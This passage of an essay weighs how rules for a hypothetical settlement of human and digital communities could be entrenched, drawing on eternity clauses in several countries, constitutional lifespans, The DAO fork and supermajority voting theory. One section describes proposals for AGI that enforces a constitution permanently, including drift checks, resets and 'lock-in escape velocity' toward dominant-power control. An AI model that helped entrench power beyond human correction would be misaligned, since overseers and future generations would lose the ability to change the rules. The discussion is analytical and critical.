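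Punishment is also a doubtful explanation for the fixed constitution's success, since agents under that constitution never spent a token on punishing others in the public goods games. The threat of punishment may have kept them contributing, or they may simply have obeyed a clear instruction to contribute 10 tokens.

All the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so six of them do not represent a society of communities with different values well. None of them was trying to capture the rules, either. The fixed constitution also did better in a resource-gathering game, but neither kind of constitution helped in a trading game, where a good decision depended on what each trader privately wanted.

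The result at 0.75 is the relevant one for the growth cap. The 10% limit may suit a world in which the other communities cannot defend themselves against a much larger E. If they later could, or if space and energy became plentiful, the cap might prevent a great deal of good without protecting anyone. A fixed cap would keep restraining E anyway, much as the fixed constitution kept making agents contribute.

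### Going around the Articles of Confederation

Rules may change even when their founders forbid change or make it nearly impossible. The unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, is an example. Congress had no power to tax, and it soon asked for a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island blocked the proposal in 1782, and a second version failed in 1786 because New York would not accept Congress's terms.

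In February 1787 Congress called a convention for the sole purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation, which could be amended only if all thirteen states agreed. Rhode Island sent no delegates. The convention threw out the Articles and wrote a new constitution that needed ratification by only nine states. George Washington became president in April 1789 while North Carolina and Rhode Island were still outside the Union. Rhode Island ratified in May 1790, by a margin of two votes, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade.

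The unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation was meant to ensure that no state had to accept terms it disliked, but it left Rhode Island with less influence than a looser rule would have. If nine states had been enough to amend the Articles, Congress would probably have won its import duty in 1782, and the states might have felt no need for a convention.

Most Americans now think that breaking the rule turned out well. But a rule that nobody can lawfully change also helps the leaders Landau worries about, who call a constituent assembly to concentrate power, because they can truthfully say that there is no lawful way to change it.

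### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to list every new constitution in every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792. Governments had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. That is the term Jefferson proposed, although most of these constitutions did not end at a planned time.

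Elkins and colleagues explain the pattern by modeling a ruler who wants more power than the constitution allows. Wars and economic crises strengthen the temptation to take it. The ruler can adapt the constitution, by amending it or getting a friendly interpretation, or can replace or suspend it. Adapting takes less effort where amendment is easy, so a flexible constitution should last longer, and their statistics support this. A constitution also tends to last longer if people see the way it was adopted as legitimate.

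Replacement usually changes a constitution much more than amendment does. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. The correlation between a constitution before and after a year of amendments was 0.98, compared with 0.53 between an old constitution and its replacement. Part of this difference must arise because people who want large changes choose replacement. But people who want one small change and have no lawful way to make it may reopen the rest of the constitution too.

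Norway is the usual example of flexibility. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports on a paper Ginsburg and Melton wrote for the 200th anniversary of the Norwegian constitution. By their count, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. They attribute Norway's success to how easily its constitution can be amended, and warn that a constitution that is too rigid "will force its subjects to replace it".

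The US Constitution is an awkward case for this theory, since it is even older than Norway's and among the hardest in the world to amend. Judges have done much of the adapting by giving new meanings to old phrases. This kept the Constitution in use, but it also gave a few unelected people much of the power that the amendment rule was meant to spread widely. The formal rule may be a poor guide to how flexible constitutions are in other countries too. Ginsburg and Melton later studied 790 constitutions and found that a country's amendment rule did not reliably predict how often it amended its constitution.

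A more serious problem is that a constitution can outlast its protections. In the model, flexibility prolongs a constitution's life partly by letting an ambitious ruler rewrite it instead of abolishing it. El Salvador's 1983 constitution, for example, is still in force, but its limits on the presidency no longer apply. The findings on lifespans are therefore evidence that flexibility helps avoid illegal replacement, but not that it protects anyone from capture.

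### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

Constitutions have so far depended on people to enforce them. Soldiers can refuse orders, judges can find a new meaning in an old clause, and a convention can ignore its instructions. This has limited the life of founders' mistakes, even under eternity clauses. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill explains how a dominant power could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can, to remove this limit:

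1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets this AGI run the country, or else builds all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI whenever the meaning is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As later AIs learn and change, it starts up the original again to check that they still have the original goal.

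MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. He thinks two countries could make a permanent treaty in much the same way, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. The five communities could enforce their four rules this way without creating a world government. But they would need to understand the inner workings of one another's AIs very well, which nobody can do yet.

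In their earlier paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the technical reasons for thinking this could work. A written constitution records very little of what its founders thought, so later judges have to guess how it applies to new cases. A stored mind could answer questions about cases nobody had foreseen.

Storing the mind safely is the easy part. Suppose there are ten copies, and each has a one in ten chance of being destroyed in a given century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and surviving copies could be used to replace any that were lost. This estimate depends on independence, and Finnveden and colleagues note that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could still destroy every copy.

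Keeping the working AIs loyal is harder, because they must learn about the world to do their jobs, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could frequently reset its AIs to an earlier state. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree. It could also have AIs that know less supervise those that have learned more.

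Some of these checks against drift would block moral progress as well as corruption. Finnveden and colleagues count it as a sign of drift if an original AI hears an accurate summary of a later AI's reasoning and concludes that the later AI has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. If South Carolina's delegates had stored such an AI in 1787 to protect the slave trade forever, it would have judged every abolitionist successor defective. Finnveden and colleagues add that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could keep its AIs away from troubling arguments, or even stop philosophical progress.

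They claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They are fairly confident about storing information and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself. They are less sure about keeping AIs loyal, and they accept that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. But enforcing a constitution may require solving only an easier version of that problem. Roughly human-level AI would be enough, and because a dominant institution could ban competing AIs, its own would not have to be the most efficient.

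If they are right, entrenchment becomes much riskier, because mistakes and outdated rules would last as long as the AI enforcing them. An AI that faithfully enforced the Articles of Confederation would have stopped the convention of 1787, and Congress might still need Rhode Island's consent to levy an import duty.

Founders might not need perfect technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years but use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This is a reason to be cautious about temporary commitments, an otherwise attractive remedy, because whoever enforces one might use the time to make it permanent.

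The same technology could protect a procedure for changing the rules. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made through a few processes it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An AI could refuse to let E bypass a vote on the growth cap while staying neutral on the outcome. It would also protect the voting procedure's mistakes, so the founders would still have to choose the procedure well.

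### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that lock-in is so easy. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) reviews MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, so it does not directly address the later essay.

Hanson objects that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlast any of their members, but their goals change a great deal. Software does not age either, yet it "consistently rots". He also rejects the idea that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning could not affect them.

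This would be a good reply to anyone who relied on immortality alone, but Finnveden and colleagues also want resets and comparisons with the original, because they expect that an AGI's values might well be mixed up with the rest of its thinking. A firm cannot regularly bring back its founders to check how its managers have changed. Hanson's examples are still relevant, since long-lived organisations have usually changed in ways that nobody planned to prevent, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

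Hanson also thinks MacAskill's takeover story depends on "foom", a scenario he considers unlikely, in which one AI improves so quickly that it overpowers everyone else. The later essay depends less on foom, because a single country could entrench its own constitution, and several countries could enforce a treaty together. A pluralist settlement would depend even less on a takeover if its members agreed to the enforcement when they joined. They might then lock themselves into a bad rule without anyone conquering them.

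Hanson thinks that even a power that did dominate the Earth would not last forever, because it would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens could upset an otherwise stable civilisation. This matters for claims about eternity, but a billion years of a bad growth cap would be enough for E.

Hanson's last objection bears most directly on a pluralist settlement. In his book, MacAskill suggests, among other things, international rules that stop any one country from becoming too populous, so that no single set of values takes over, which is very close to the growth cap. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition is itself a danger. He accepts that free competition might make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator. He suspects that many people want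 such a regulator because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition.

Hanson offers this as a guess, and Bostrom gives a reason to doubt it. He argues that uploads could copy themselves fast enough to transform a population within months if nobody regulated their growth. But the danger Hanson describes is real. To enforce a 10% cap, the tribunal would have to inspect every computer that might be running an uncounted mind and have enough force to shut down the ones it found. A tribunal with that much power could also stop the communities from repealing the cap.

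## Do unamendable clauses hold in practice?

Unamendable clauses still depend on judges, politicians and voters, because nobody has yet built an AI that can enforce a constitution. Some have lasted for generations, but Portugal's parliament rewrote the one in its constitution, and a Honduran court declared that one in Honduras did not apply.

In 2013, the Israeli legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found unamendable clauses in 172 of 537 constitutions, or 32%, a count cited in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu 2017). He later found them in 212 of 742, or 29%. The percentages probably differ because the second survey is larger. If it includes every constitution in the first, it added 205, and only about one in five of those had such a clause.

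Both surveys include constitutions that are no longer in force, and older constitutions seldom had eternity clauses. In the larger survey, these clauses appear in 17% of constitutions written before 1945, 27% of those written from 1945 to 1988, and 54% of those written since. Under a looser definition, about four in five of the constitutions in force at the end of 2015 put some extra restriction on amendments, but this includes bans that apply only in wartime and articles that need a larger majority to amend.

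The clauses also vary in how much they protect. Norway's clause, the oldest still in force, dates from 1814 and forbids amendments that contradict the constitution's spirit or principles. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns that such vague wording may cause more uncertainty than stability, because nobody can tell in advance what it forbids. Other clauses protect something as specific as the length of a president's term.

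### Why a properly passed amendment might be invalid

It seems odd to call an amendment unconstitutional when it has passed by the correct procedure and become part of the constitution. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), Roznai argues that it makes sense if the power to amend is a delegated one:

1. The people have an original power to make a constitution.
2. Through the constitution, they give a parliament or some other body a smaller power to amend it.
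3. A delegate may use a power only on the terms on which it received it.
4. The amending body therefore may not destroy the constitution that created it, or remove the principles that give that constitution its identity.

If the power to amend a constitution is delegated, it would be limited even where the text has no eternity clause. An eternity clause would also protect itself from amendment, because a delegate that could delete its own limits would not really have any.

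But these limits bind only the delegated power to amend. Roznai accepts that the people keep their original power and may use it to make a new constitution without the unamendable clause. For example, under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt another constitution. Roznai also argues that judges should defer more to amendments made through procedures that closely involve the people.

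It is hard to tell the people from a party that claims to speak for them. Halmai doubts that an eternity clause would have stopped Orbán's party in 2011, since the party could have written a new constitution anyway. The problem is worse in a pluralist settlement, which may not have a single people. If the original power belongs to everyone in the five communities together, E's members will hold most of it from the thirtieth year and could use it to abolish the growth cap. If it belongs to the communities separately, one of them could stop the others from ever replacing the rules.

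The line between amending the settlement and destroying it is also unclear. Raising the cap from 10% to 12% looks like an amendment, while letting E double every ten days would probably destroy the settlement. In most countries, judges decide where the line falls between those two cases.

### Germany's answer to Weimar

The Weimar constitution of 1919 let two thirds of the Reichstag change anything in it. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by that majority, with the Communist deputies in prison, in hiding or in exile. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution.

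Article 79(3) of West Germany's Basic Law, written in 1949, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in two other articles, which cover human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the welfare state. Its drafters did not think the clause would prevent another dictatorship. Thomas Dehler, later West Germany's first justice minister, told them it would at least deny a dictator the mask of legality.

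Germany's Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). It came close in 1970, when three of the eight judges hearing the case wanted to reject an amendment that let the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned or letting them go to court. The majority upheld the amendment by reading the clause narrowly.

The clause has had more influence on Germany's relations with the European Union. In 2009 the court allowed Germany to ratify the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the Union more powers, but struck down an accompanying law because it gave the German parliament too little say. The court added that parliament could not take Germany into a European federal state, since only the people could do that, by adopting a new constitution. Suteu cites the ruling as an example of a court using an eternity clause to resist integration.

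Germany's unamendable clause has a good record, but it has not been severely tested. No government since 1949 has had both the votes and the wish to abolish German democracy. Parliament has also amended the rest of the Basic Law more than sixty times, so politicians have rarely needed to fight over the part they cannot change.

### India's basic structure

India's constitution has no eternity clause. Parliament can amend most articles by a two-thirds vote of the members present, and by 1973 it had done so easily and often. Indira Gandhi's government had passed three amendments that greatly strengthened parliament. One let parliament restrict fundamental rights, which the Supreme Court had earlier forbidden it to do. Another protected particular land reform laws from the courts. The third let legislatures protect other laws simply by declaring that they served certain social goals.

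Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery that stood to lose land, challenged the amendments before a bench of thirteen judges. On 24 April 1973 they decided by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any article but could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". On that basis they struck down the part of the third amendment that kept the courts from checking a legislature's declaration.

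According to Friedman's *Dead Hand Constitutionalism*, Justice Khanna, whose vote decided the case, argued that to amend a constitution means to change it while it keeps its identity, so a power to amend cannot include a power to destroy. This is close to Roznai's theory, but it relies on the meaning of one word. The judges in the majority also gave different lists of what the basic structure contained, with entries such as federalism, secularism and judicial independence.

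The court nearly overturned the doctrine soon after adopting it. Within two days of the decision, the government made one of the dissenters, A. N. Ray, chief justice ahead of three more senior judges who had voted with the majority. In 1975, after Gandhi had declared a state of emergency, Ray assembled another thirteen judges to reconsider the decision, but he dissolved the bench after two days of argument. The court has used the doctrine repeatedly, including in 1975 to strike down an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's own election.

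The Indian Supreme Court's decision of October 2015 is harder to defend. Judges had been choosing new judges since the 1990s. In 2014 parliament voted almost unanimously to replace this system with a commission of three judges, the law minister and two eminent outsiders, and more than half of the states ratified the change. The court struck it down by four votes to one, reasoning that judicial independence is part of the constitution's basic structure and that the commission would threaten it.

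That fear was reasonable, because any two members of the commission could have blocked an appointment. But the unelected judges were deciding whether to keep their own power, so Madison's objection to legislators who judge questions in which they are parties also applies to them.

### Portugal's irreversible socialism

Portugal's 1976 constitution, adopted two years after soldiers overthrew a long right-wing dictatorship, committed the country to a classless society and described the nationalization of industry as irreversible. Article 290 listed fifteen things that no amendment could change. Most were common democratic principles, such as free elections and independent courts, but the list also included collective ownership of the main means of production and democratic planning of the economy.

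By the late 1980s Portugal had joined the European Community, and its two largest parties wanted a more open economy. Together they held the two-thirds majority in parliament needed for an ordinary amendment. In 1989 they deleted one item from the constitution's list of unamendable provisions and rewrote the two economic ones, so the constitution now protects a mixture of public, private and cooperative ownership. The rest of the list remains, renumbered as Article 288.

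Some Portuguese lawyers had already developed a theory that allowed this. The list did not protect itself from amendment, so parliament could first remove an item from it and then change the article that the item had protected. The theory calls for two separate amendments, but in 1989 parliament did both at once. Roznai rejects the theory because it lets parliament, which amends the constitution as a delegate, remove the limits on its delegated power. Other scholars reply that a strict reading would only have forced Portugal to replace the whole constitution to sell some state-owned factories.

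Portugal's unamendable clause failed to hold, but the result seems to me fairly good. The socialist items were one side's economic programme, and a broad majority removed them without touching the protection of elections or courts. However, the same parties could have removed the protection of free elections in the same way.

### Honduras and its term limit

The Honduran constitution of 1982, adopted after years of military rule, limited presidents to one four-year term. Article 374 prohibited amending this limit and, unlike the Portuguese list, also prohibited amending itself. Under another article, an official who proposed to change the limit would lose office immediately and could not hold another for ten years.

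In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on whether voters wanted to elect an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents believed that he wanted to stay in power. The Supreme Court ordered his arrest, and on 28 June soldiers took him from his house and flew him to Costa Rica. Friedman partly blames the clause for the crisis and thinks such clauses are especially dangerous in new democracies, where people are more willing to act outside the law. The clause gave Zelaya's opponents a legal argument, but exiling him went well beyond what it required.

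The limit ended six years later without a new constitution or an amendment. In 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the five judges of the court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president in 2014. In April 2015 the new judges held that the ban on re-election violated human rights, including the right to stand for office and the right to argue for changing the ban. They declared it inapplicable, and Hernández won a second term in 2017 in an election that his opponents considered fraudulent.

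The judges used an idea meant to protect constitutions from bad amendments to strike down part of an original constitution. Their free speech argument had some merit, since punishing a politician for proposing a change is extreme. But they could have removed the punishment and kept the limit.

### Changing unalterable code

Computer code can look more secure than a constitution because it runs without needing an official to obey it. Thousands of independently owned computers keep identical copies of Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and programs. People could store programs on it that nobody was supposed to be able to alter, and enthusiasts liked to say that "code is law".

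In the spring of 2016 investors put about $150 million into one of these programs, an investment fund called The DAO. On 17 June someone exploited an error in its code to take about 3.6 million units of ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. The program prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, so others had time to debate what to do.

Some thought the attacker had only used the code as written, and that changing the record once would make every later promise worthless. Others saw no reason to respect a theft. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% supported a change, although the owners of most ether did not vote. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. The dissenters kept running the old software. Their version, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and in its records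 the attacker kept the money.

The code was unalterable only as long as the people who ran the computers chose to leave it alone. But dissenters fared much better than the losers of a constitutional dispute usually do, because a digital record can be copied. Anyone who owned ether before the split owned it in both versions afterwards.

Communities cannot copy their land, and some rules are useless to a group if no one else follows them. If E left so that it could grow freely, A, B, C and D could keep obeying the 10% cap, but it would no longer protect them, because E was the only community it restrained.

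### Enforcement, self-protection and support

The wording of a clause explains little about whether it lasts. Honduras had a precise clause that also barred its own amendment, while India had no unamendable clause at all. Such a bar would have ruled out Portugal's method of amending the list of protected matters, but it did not help in Honduras, where the clause failed without any amendment. El Salvador's ban on amending the principle of alternation in the presidency did not save that principle either.

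Who enforces the clause matters more. India's doctrine survived because a later bench did not overturn it, whereas judges whom opponents of the Honduran limit had helped to install struck that limit down. Turkey's Constitutional Court used to strike down amendments that violated the constitution's unamendable articles, but it has become much more cautious. Ergun Özbudun attributes this to the governing party having gained almost complete control of the judiciary, according to Garlicki and Roznai's *Introduction* to a 2019 collection of essays on European eternity clauses.

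Even so, an unamendable clause can last without anyone to enforce it if no powerful group wants to break it. France has declared its republican form of government unamendable since 1884, but its Constitutional Council refuses to review amendments. The republic survives because hardly anyone in French politics wants a king. In July 1940, after the German invasion, the clause did not stop the French parliament from voting 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain write a new constitution, and the next day he replaced the republic with a dictatorship.

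Presidential term limits are a harder test, because they always restrict someone powerful. ConstitutionNet names four formerly authoritarian countries that have made these limits unamendable: Honduras, El Salvador, Niger and Mauritania. In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja dissolved the constitutional court in 2009 and held a referendum on a new constitution that let him stay, and soldiers overthrew him a few months later. Only Mauritania's limit has held. President Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who had first taken power in a coup, stepped down in 2019 after two terms. Four countries are too few to give a failure rate, especially since drafters probably choose such clauses where they expect trouble.

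An unamendable clause can still make a takeover slower and harder. Judges can cite it, opponents can rally around it, and a government that breaks it has to do so openly. It does little against a foreign army. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 despite a Ukrainian clause against giving up territory. Garlicki and Roznai doubt that it does much against gradual erosion either, since a government can make many small changes that together wreck a democracy, although no single one is serious enough for a court to reject.

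An eternity clause for the growth cap would be strongest in the early years, when it would be least needed because four of the five communities would want to keep the cap. Once E was in the majority, the clause would depend on a tribunal that E might by then have helped to choose.

### Giving judges the last word

Constitutional scholar Silvia Suteu doubts that eternity clauses can be democratic. In her doctoral thesis, *Eternity and the constitution*, she argues that they rank some constitutional norms above others, and that courts then guard this ranking whether or not they were asked to. The highest-ranked norms are usually a society's most basic values. Judges have no objective standard for applying these values, so they fall back on their own ideology.

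The Czech Republic is a good example. In 2009 its government fell, and nearly all the parties wanted an early election. The normal route was slow, so parliament passed a one-off constitutional act to shorten its own term. The vote was 172 to 9 in the lower house and 56 to 8 in the upper. Parliament had done much the same a decade earlier without trouble, but this time a member who would lose his seat went to court. The Constitutional Court cancelled the election under a clause protecting "the essential requirements for a democratic state governed by the rule of law".

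The court's concern was reasonable, since a majority that can change the election date case by case could abuse that power. But it is odd to treat an early election as a threat to democracy. Parliament responded by adopting a general rule allowing it to dissolve itself, but by then the agreement to hold the election had broken down.

Suteu also objects that drafters often write unamendable clauses at the end of a war or a dictatorship, when the strongest group can present its own preferences as the foundations of the state. In *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024), she examines Turkey, whose unamendable articles make the state secular, indivisible and Turkish-speaking. Turkish courts banned 27 parties between 1961 and 2019, mostly Kurdish parties accused of separatism and Islamist parties accused of threatening secularism. One of the Islamist parties, the Welfare Party, had recently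 led the government.

In 2008 the Constitutional Court also struck down an amendment that would have let women wear headscarves at university. Suteu thinks the court's rigid idea of democracy weakened competition between parties and, in the long run, helped the present ruling party to dominate. The link to that party's dominance is hard to prove, but Kurdish and religious voters could reasonably conclude that the state's permanent values were not theirs.

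Israel has no written eternity clause, but it bars parties from elections if they deny that Israel is a Jewish and democratic state. Suteu sees this as a hidden form of unamendability, since it keeps certain proposals out of parliament. A 2018 law defined Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people without mentioning democracy or equality. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2021, with the only Arab judge dissenting.

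Defenders reply that somebody has to stop a majority from abolishing the next election, and that courts usually have less to gain from a takeover than governments do. Garlicki and Roznai add that a court that enforces an eternity clause in the text is following the constitution's own logic. They concede that the objection is strongest where judges infer the limits themselves, as they did in India. On Roznai's theory, the people can overrule even those judges by making a new constitution, but in a country of India's size that is not a realistic way to reverse a decision about judicial appointments.

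In another essay in their collection, Ali Acar finds that courts rarely strike down amendments where democracy works well and do so more readily where it works badly. Defenders could take this as evidence that judges step in when needed. It fits Suteu's view equally well, because an overbearing court may be one reason a democracy works badly.

A narrower clause would meet some of her criticism. In 2017 the German court declined to ban the neo-Nazi NPD, partly because the party was too weak to achieve its aims. It also held that a party may oppose things that Article 79(3) protects, as long as it accepts human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A German party can therefore campaign for a monarchy even though parliament could not introduce one by amendment, which some German lawyers find absurd.

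I think the German court was right, and the distinction would matter a great deal to E. If the five communities made the growth cap unamendable, E's members might still be free to argue against it and persuade the others to make a new settlement. Under a rule like the Honduran one, an E official who asked for a higher cap would lose office for asking. The four human communities would then be less likely to hear if they had made a mistake.

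### Taking amendments away from the courts

Governments that lose these cases, or expect to, can in theory amend the constitution to stop courts from reviewing amendments. India tried this in 1976, during the Emergency, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1980 as a violation of the constitution's basic structure.

Slovakia's Constitutional Court was more successful. In January 2019 it struck down an amendment that required judges to pass a security check. Garlicki and Roznai note that this was the first time a European court had overturned an amendment for breaching purely implicit limits. In 2020 the Slovak parliament amended the constitution to deny the court that power.

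In Mexico's 2024 election, the governing coalition won about 54% of the vote and 73% of the seats in the lower house. That September it amended the constitution so that voters would elect all the country's judges. On 31 October, when the Supreme Court was about to consider a challenge, another amendment barred courts from hearing any case against the content of an amendment, including cases already under way. Five days later, seven of the eleven justices were ready to strike down part of the judicial reform, but they needed eight votes. The coalition argued that a handful of appointed judges should not overrule two thirds of Congress and most of the state legislatures. This is a serious argument in general, but it is weaker when the amendment replaces the judges.

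Pakistan's constitution has barred courts since 1985 from questioning an amendment on any ground. In 2015 a majority of the Supreme Court nevertheless claimed the power to strike down amendments that destroyed the constitution's main features, although the court upheld the amendments it was reviewing. In November 2025 parliament passed an amendment that moved constitutional cases to a new court, and the government chose that court's first judges. The amendment also gave the president and the head of the army lifelong immunity from prosecution. Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

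A ban on review protects whichever party has enough votes to amend the constitution, which may not be the party that introduced the ban. In Hungary, Fidesz introduced such a ban, and it ended up protecting Tisza's amendment.

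## How large a majority should an amendment need?

Founders who distrust both eternity clauses and the judges who apply them can let a rule be amended, but only by a supermajority. Madison never explained why the fraction should be three quarters, but economists have since tried to work out what the right fraction depends on.

### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person who must choose a voting rule before she knows what questions will come up. She expects two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the harm she suffers when others decide against her wishes. They fall as the required majority grows and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would hurt her. *Decision-making costs* are the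 time and effort of reaching agreement, and rise as the required majority grows.

Decision-making costs rise fastest near unanimity. If a proposal needs only some of the voters, its supporters can ignore anyone who asks too much and turn to someone else. If it needs all of them, each voter can hold out for most of the benefit in return for her consent, as Rhode Island could under the Articles of Confederation. But Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that if these costs were the only consideration, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship.

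The best voting rule is the one with the lowest total burden. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for the five communities. In this example, being outvoted on the dangerous rule is four times as bad as being outvoted on the minor one.

| Communities that must agree | Cost of agreeing | Cost of being outvoted (minor rule) | Total (minor rule) | Cost of being outvoted (dangerous rule) | Total (dangerous rule) |
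|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 24 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | **5** | 12 | 14 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | **9** |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The agreement of three communities should be enough to change the minor rule, but changing the dangerous one should require four. Buchanan and Tullock also favour a higher threshold for changing established rights, especially property rights, because people can lose a great deal when a majority redefines them. They mention cities where a zoning board needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes how an owner may use a piece of land. They also find nothing special about a simple majority, which is just one of many possible thresholds.

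One weakness of applying this argument to a pluralist settlement is that a high threshold also protects existing bad rules, as the slave trade clause did. Buchanan and Tullock partly allow for this by counting the agreements that never happen as a cost of strict rules.

The other weakness is Buchanan and Tullock's assumption that the person choosing a rule can't predict whether she will be in the majority or the minority, when people usually can. They accept that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion into predictable coalitions, one of which already has the advantage. They add that some movement between groups can be enough to solve this. But a human can't easily become a digital mind, so everyone in the settlement knows whom the growth cap restrains. The analysis fits the tribunal's procedures better, since any community might be the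 next to appear before it.

### Why 64%?

Another reason to require more than half of the votes is to prevent cycles, in which a group replaces one rule with a second, the second with a third, and eventually returns to the first, with a majority in favour of every step. High thresholds alone do not prevent this. Suppose the five communities are considering five packages of rules, and they rank them as follows, from best to worst:

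- A: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- B: 2, 3, 4, 5, 1
- C: 3, 4, 5, 1, 2
- D: 4, 5, 1, 2, 3
- E: 5, 1, 2, 3, 4

Four of the five communities prefer package 1 to package 2. Four also prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1. A rule requiring four fifths to agree would therefore let them cycle through the packages forever.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, note that cycles like this are possible under any rule short of unanimity if voters' preferences are unrestricted. They show that a 64% majority is enough to prevent cycles when voters' attitudes are similar enough. Their result requires one condition on each voter's preferences and another on how opinions are distributed.

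In a simple version, each package is a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, and each voter prefers whichever package is closer to her own ideal. The voters' ideals are spread evenly over a region without dents or gaps. When two packages compete, a straight boundary separates the supporters of one from the supporters of the other. If there are *n* issues, the side that does not contain the average of all the ideals can hold at most this share of the voters:

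1 − (*n* / (*n* + 1))^*n*

The limit is 50% with one issue, about 56% with two and about 58% with three. It never exceeds 63.2%, however many issues there are. Under a 64% rule, a voter whose ideal is exactly average would therefore support every amendment that passes. The amendments can't go in circles because her preferences don't. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives more general conditions under which no proposal can win 64% against the average voter's favourite.

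The theorem gives a settlement less guidance than its precise figure implies. Communities with different values may cluster far apart, and three equal clusters can produce a cycle in which two thirds of voters support each change. A vote on the growth cap alone might not need protection from cycles. If each voter has a preferred cap and likes other caps less the further they are from it, the median voter's preferred cap beats every other by simple majority. The theorem also does not protect minorities, because as E grows, the average voter's ideal moves towards what E's members want.

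### Voting rules that survive a vote

A group can also vote on how large its majorities should be. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) studies which voting rules would survive such a vote. In its model, a constitution consists of *s*, the number of votes an ordinary decision needs, and *S*, the number needed to change *s*. A constitution is *self-stable* if no other value of *s* has the support of *S* or more voters.

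One of their examples has ten voters and uses the same number for both purposes. The voters will later decide whether to make a change, but aren't yet certain what they will want. Four cautious voters each have a 1% chance of supporting the change, and six reformers each have a 99% chance. A voter wants the change to pass only when she is likely to be among its supporters.

If exactly four people support the change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has about a two-thirds chance of being one of them. With only three supporters, that chance is slightly below one half. Reformers therefore want the change to need four votes. By the same reasoning, cautious voters want it to need eight, because the first six supporters will probably all be reformers.

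If the group starts with a simple majority of six, the reformers have just enough votes to lower the requirement to four. But the four cautious voters can then raise it to eight by themselves. The requirement stays at eight because the six reformers don't have enough votes to lower it again. Only seven and eight are self-stable in this group.

A stricter rule for amendments does not always solve the problem. Barbera and Jackson give another example with five cautious voters and eleven reformers. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of nine votes, and changing that rule needs two thirds, which is eleven votes. All the reformers would prefer a threshold below nine, so they have exactly enough votes to change the rule. If changing the rule required unanimity instead, simple majority rule would always be self-stable, because somebody would object to raising the threshold and somebody to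 lowering it.

Differences between voters cause the instability. If everyone is equally likely to support change, everyone prefers simple majority rule, even if they are all very cautious. This is a problem for a pluralist settlement, whose members differ a great deal.

Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. This made the rule unstable in the same way as Hungary's four-fifths paragraph. In 2000, 53.4% voted to lower the threshold to 55%.

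Barbera and Jackson do not claim that a self-stable constitution is a good one. Their model assumes a fixed population with equal votes, so it does not cover a community that grows. In their first example, a requirement of seven votes would stop being self-stable if two more reformers joined, because there would then be eight reformers, enough to lower it.

### Refusing a change that everyone likes

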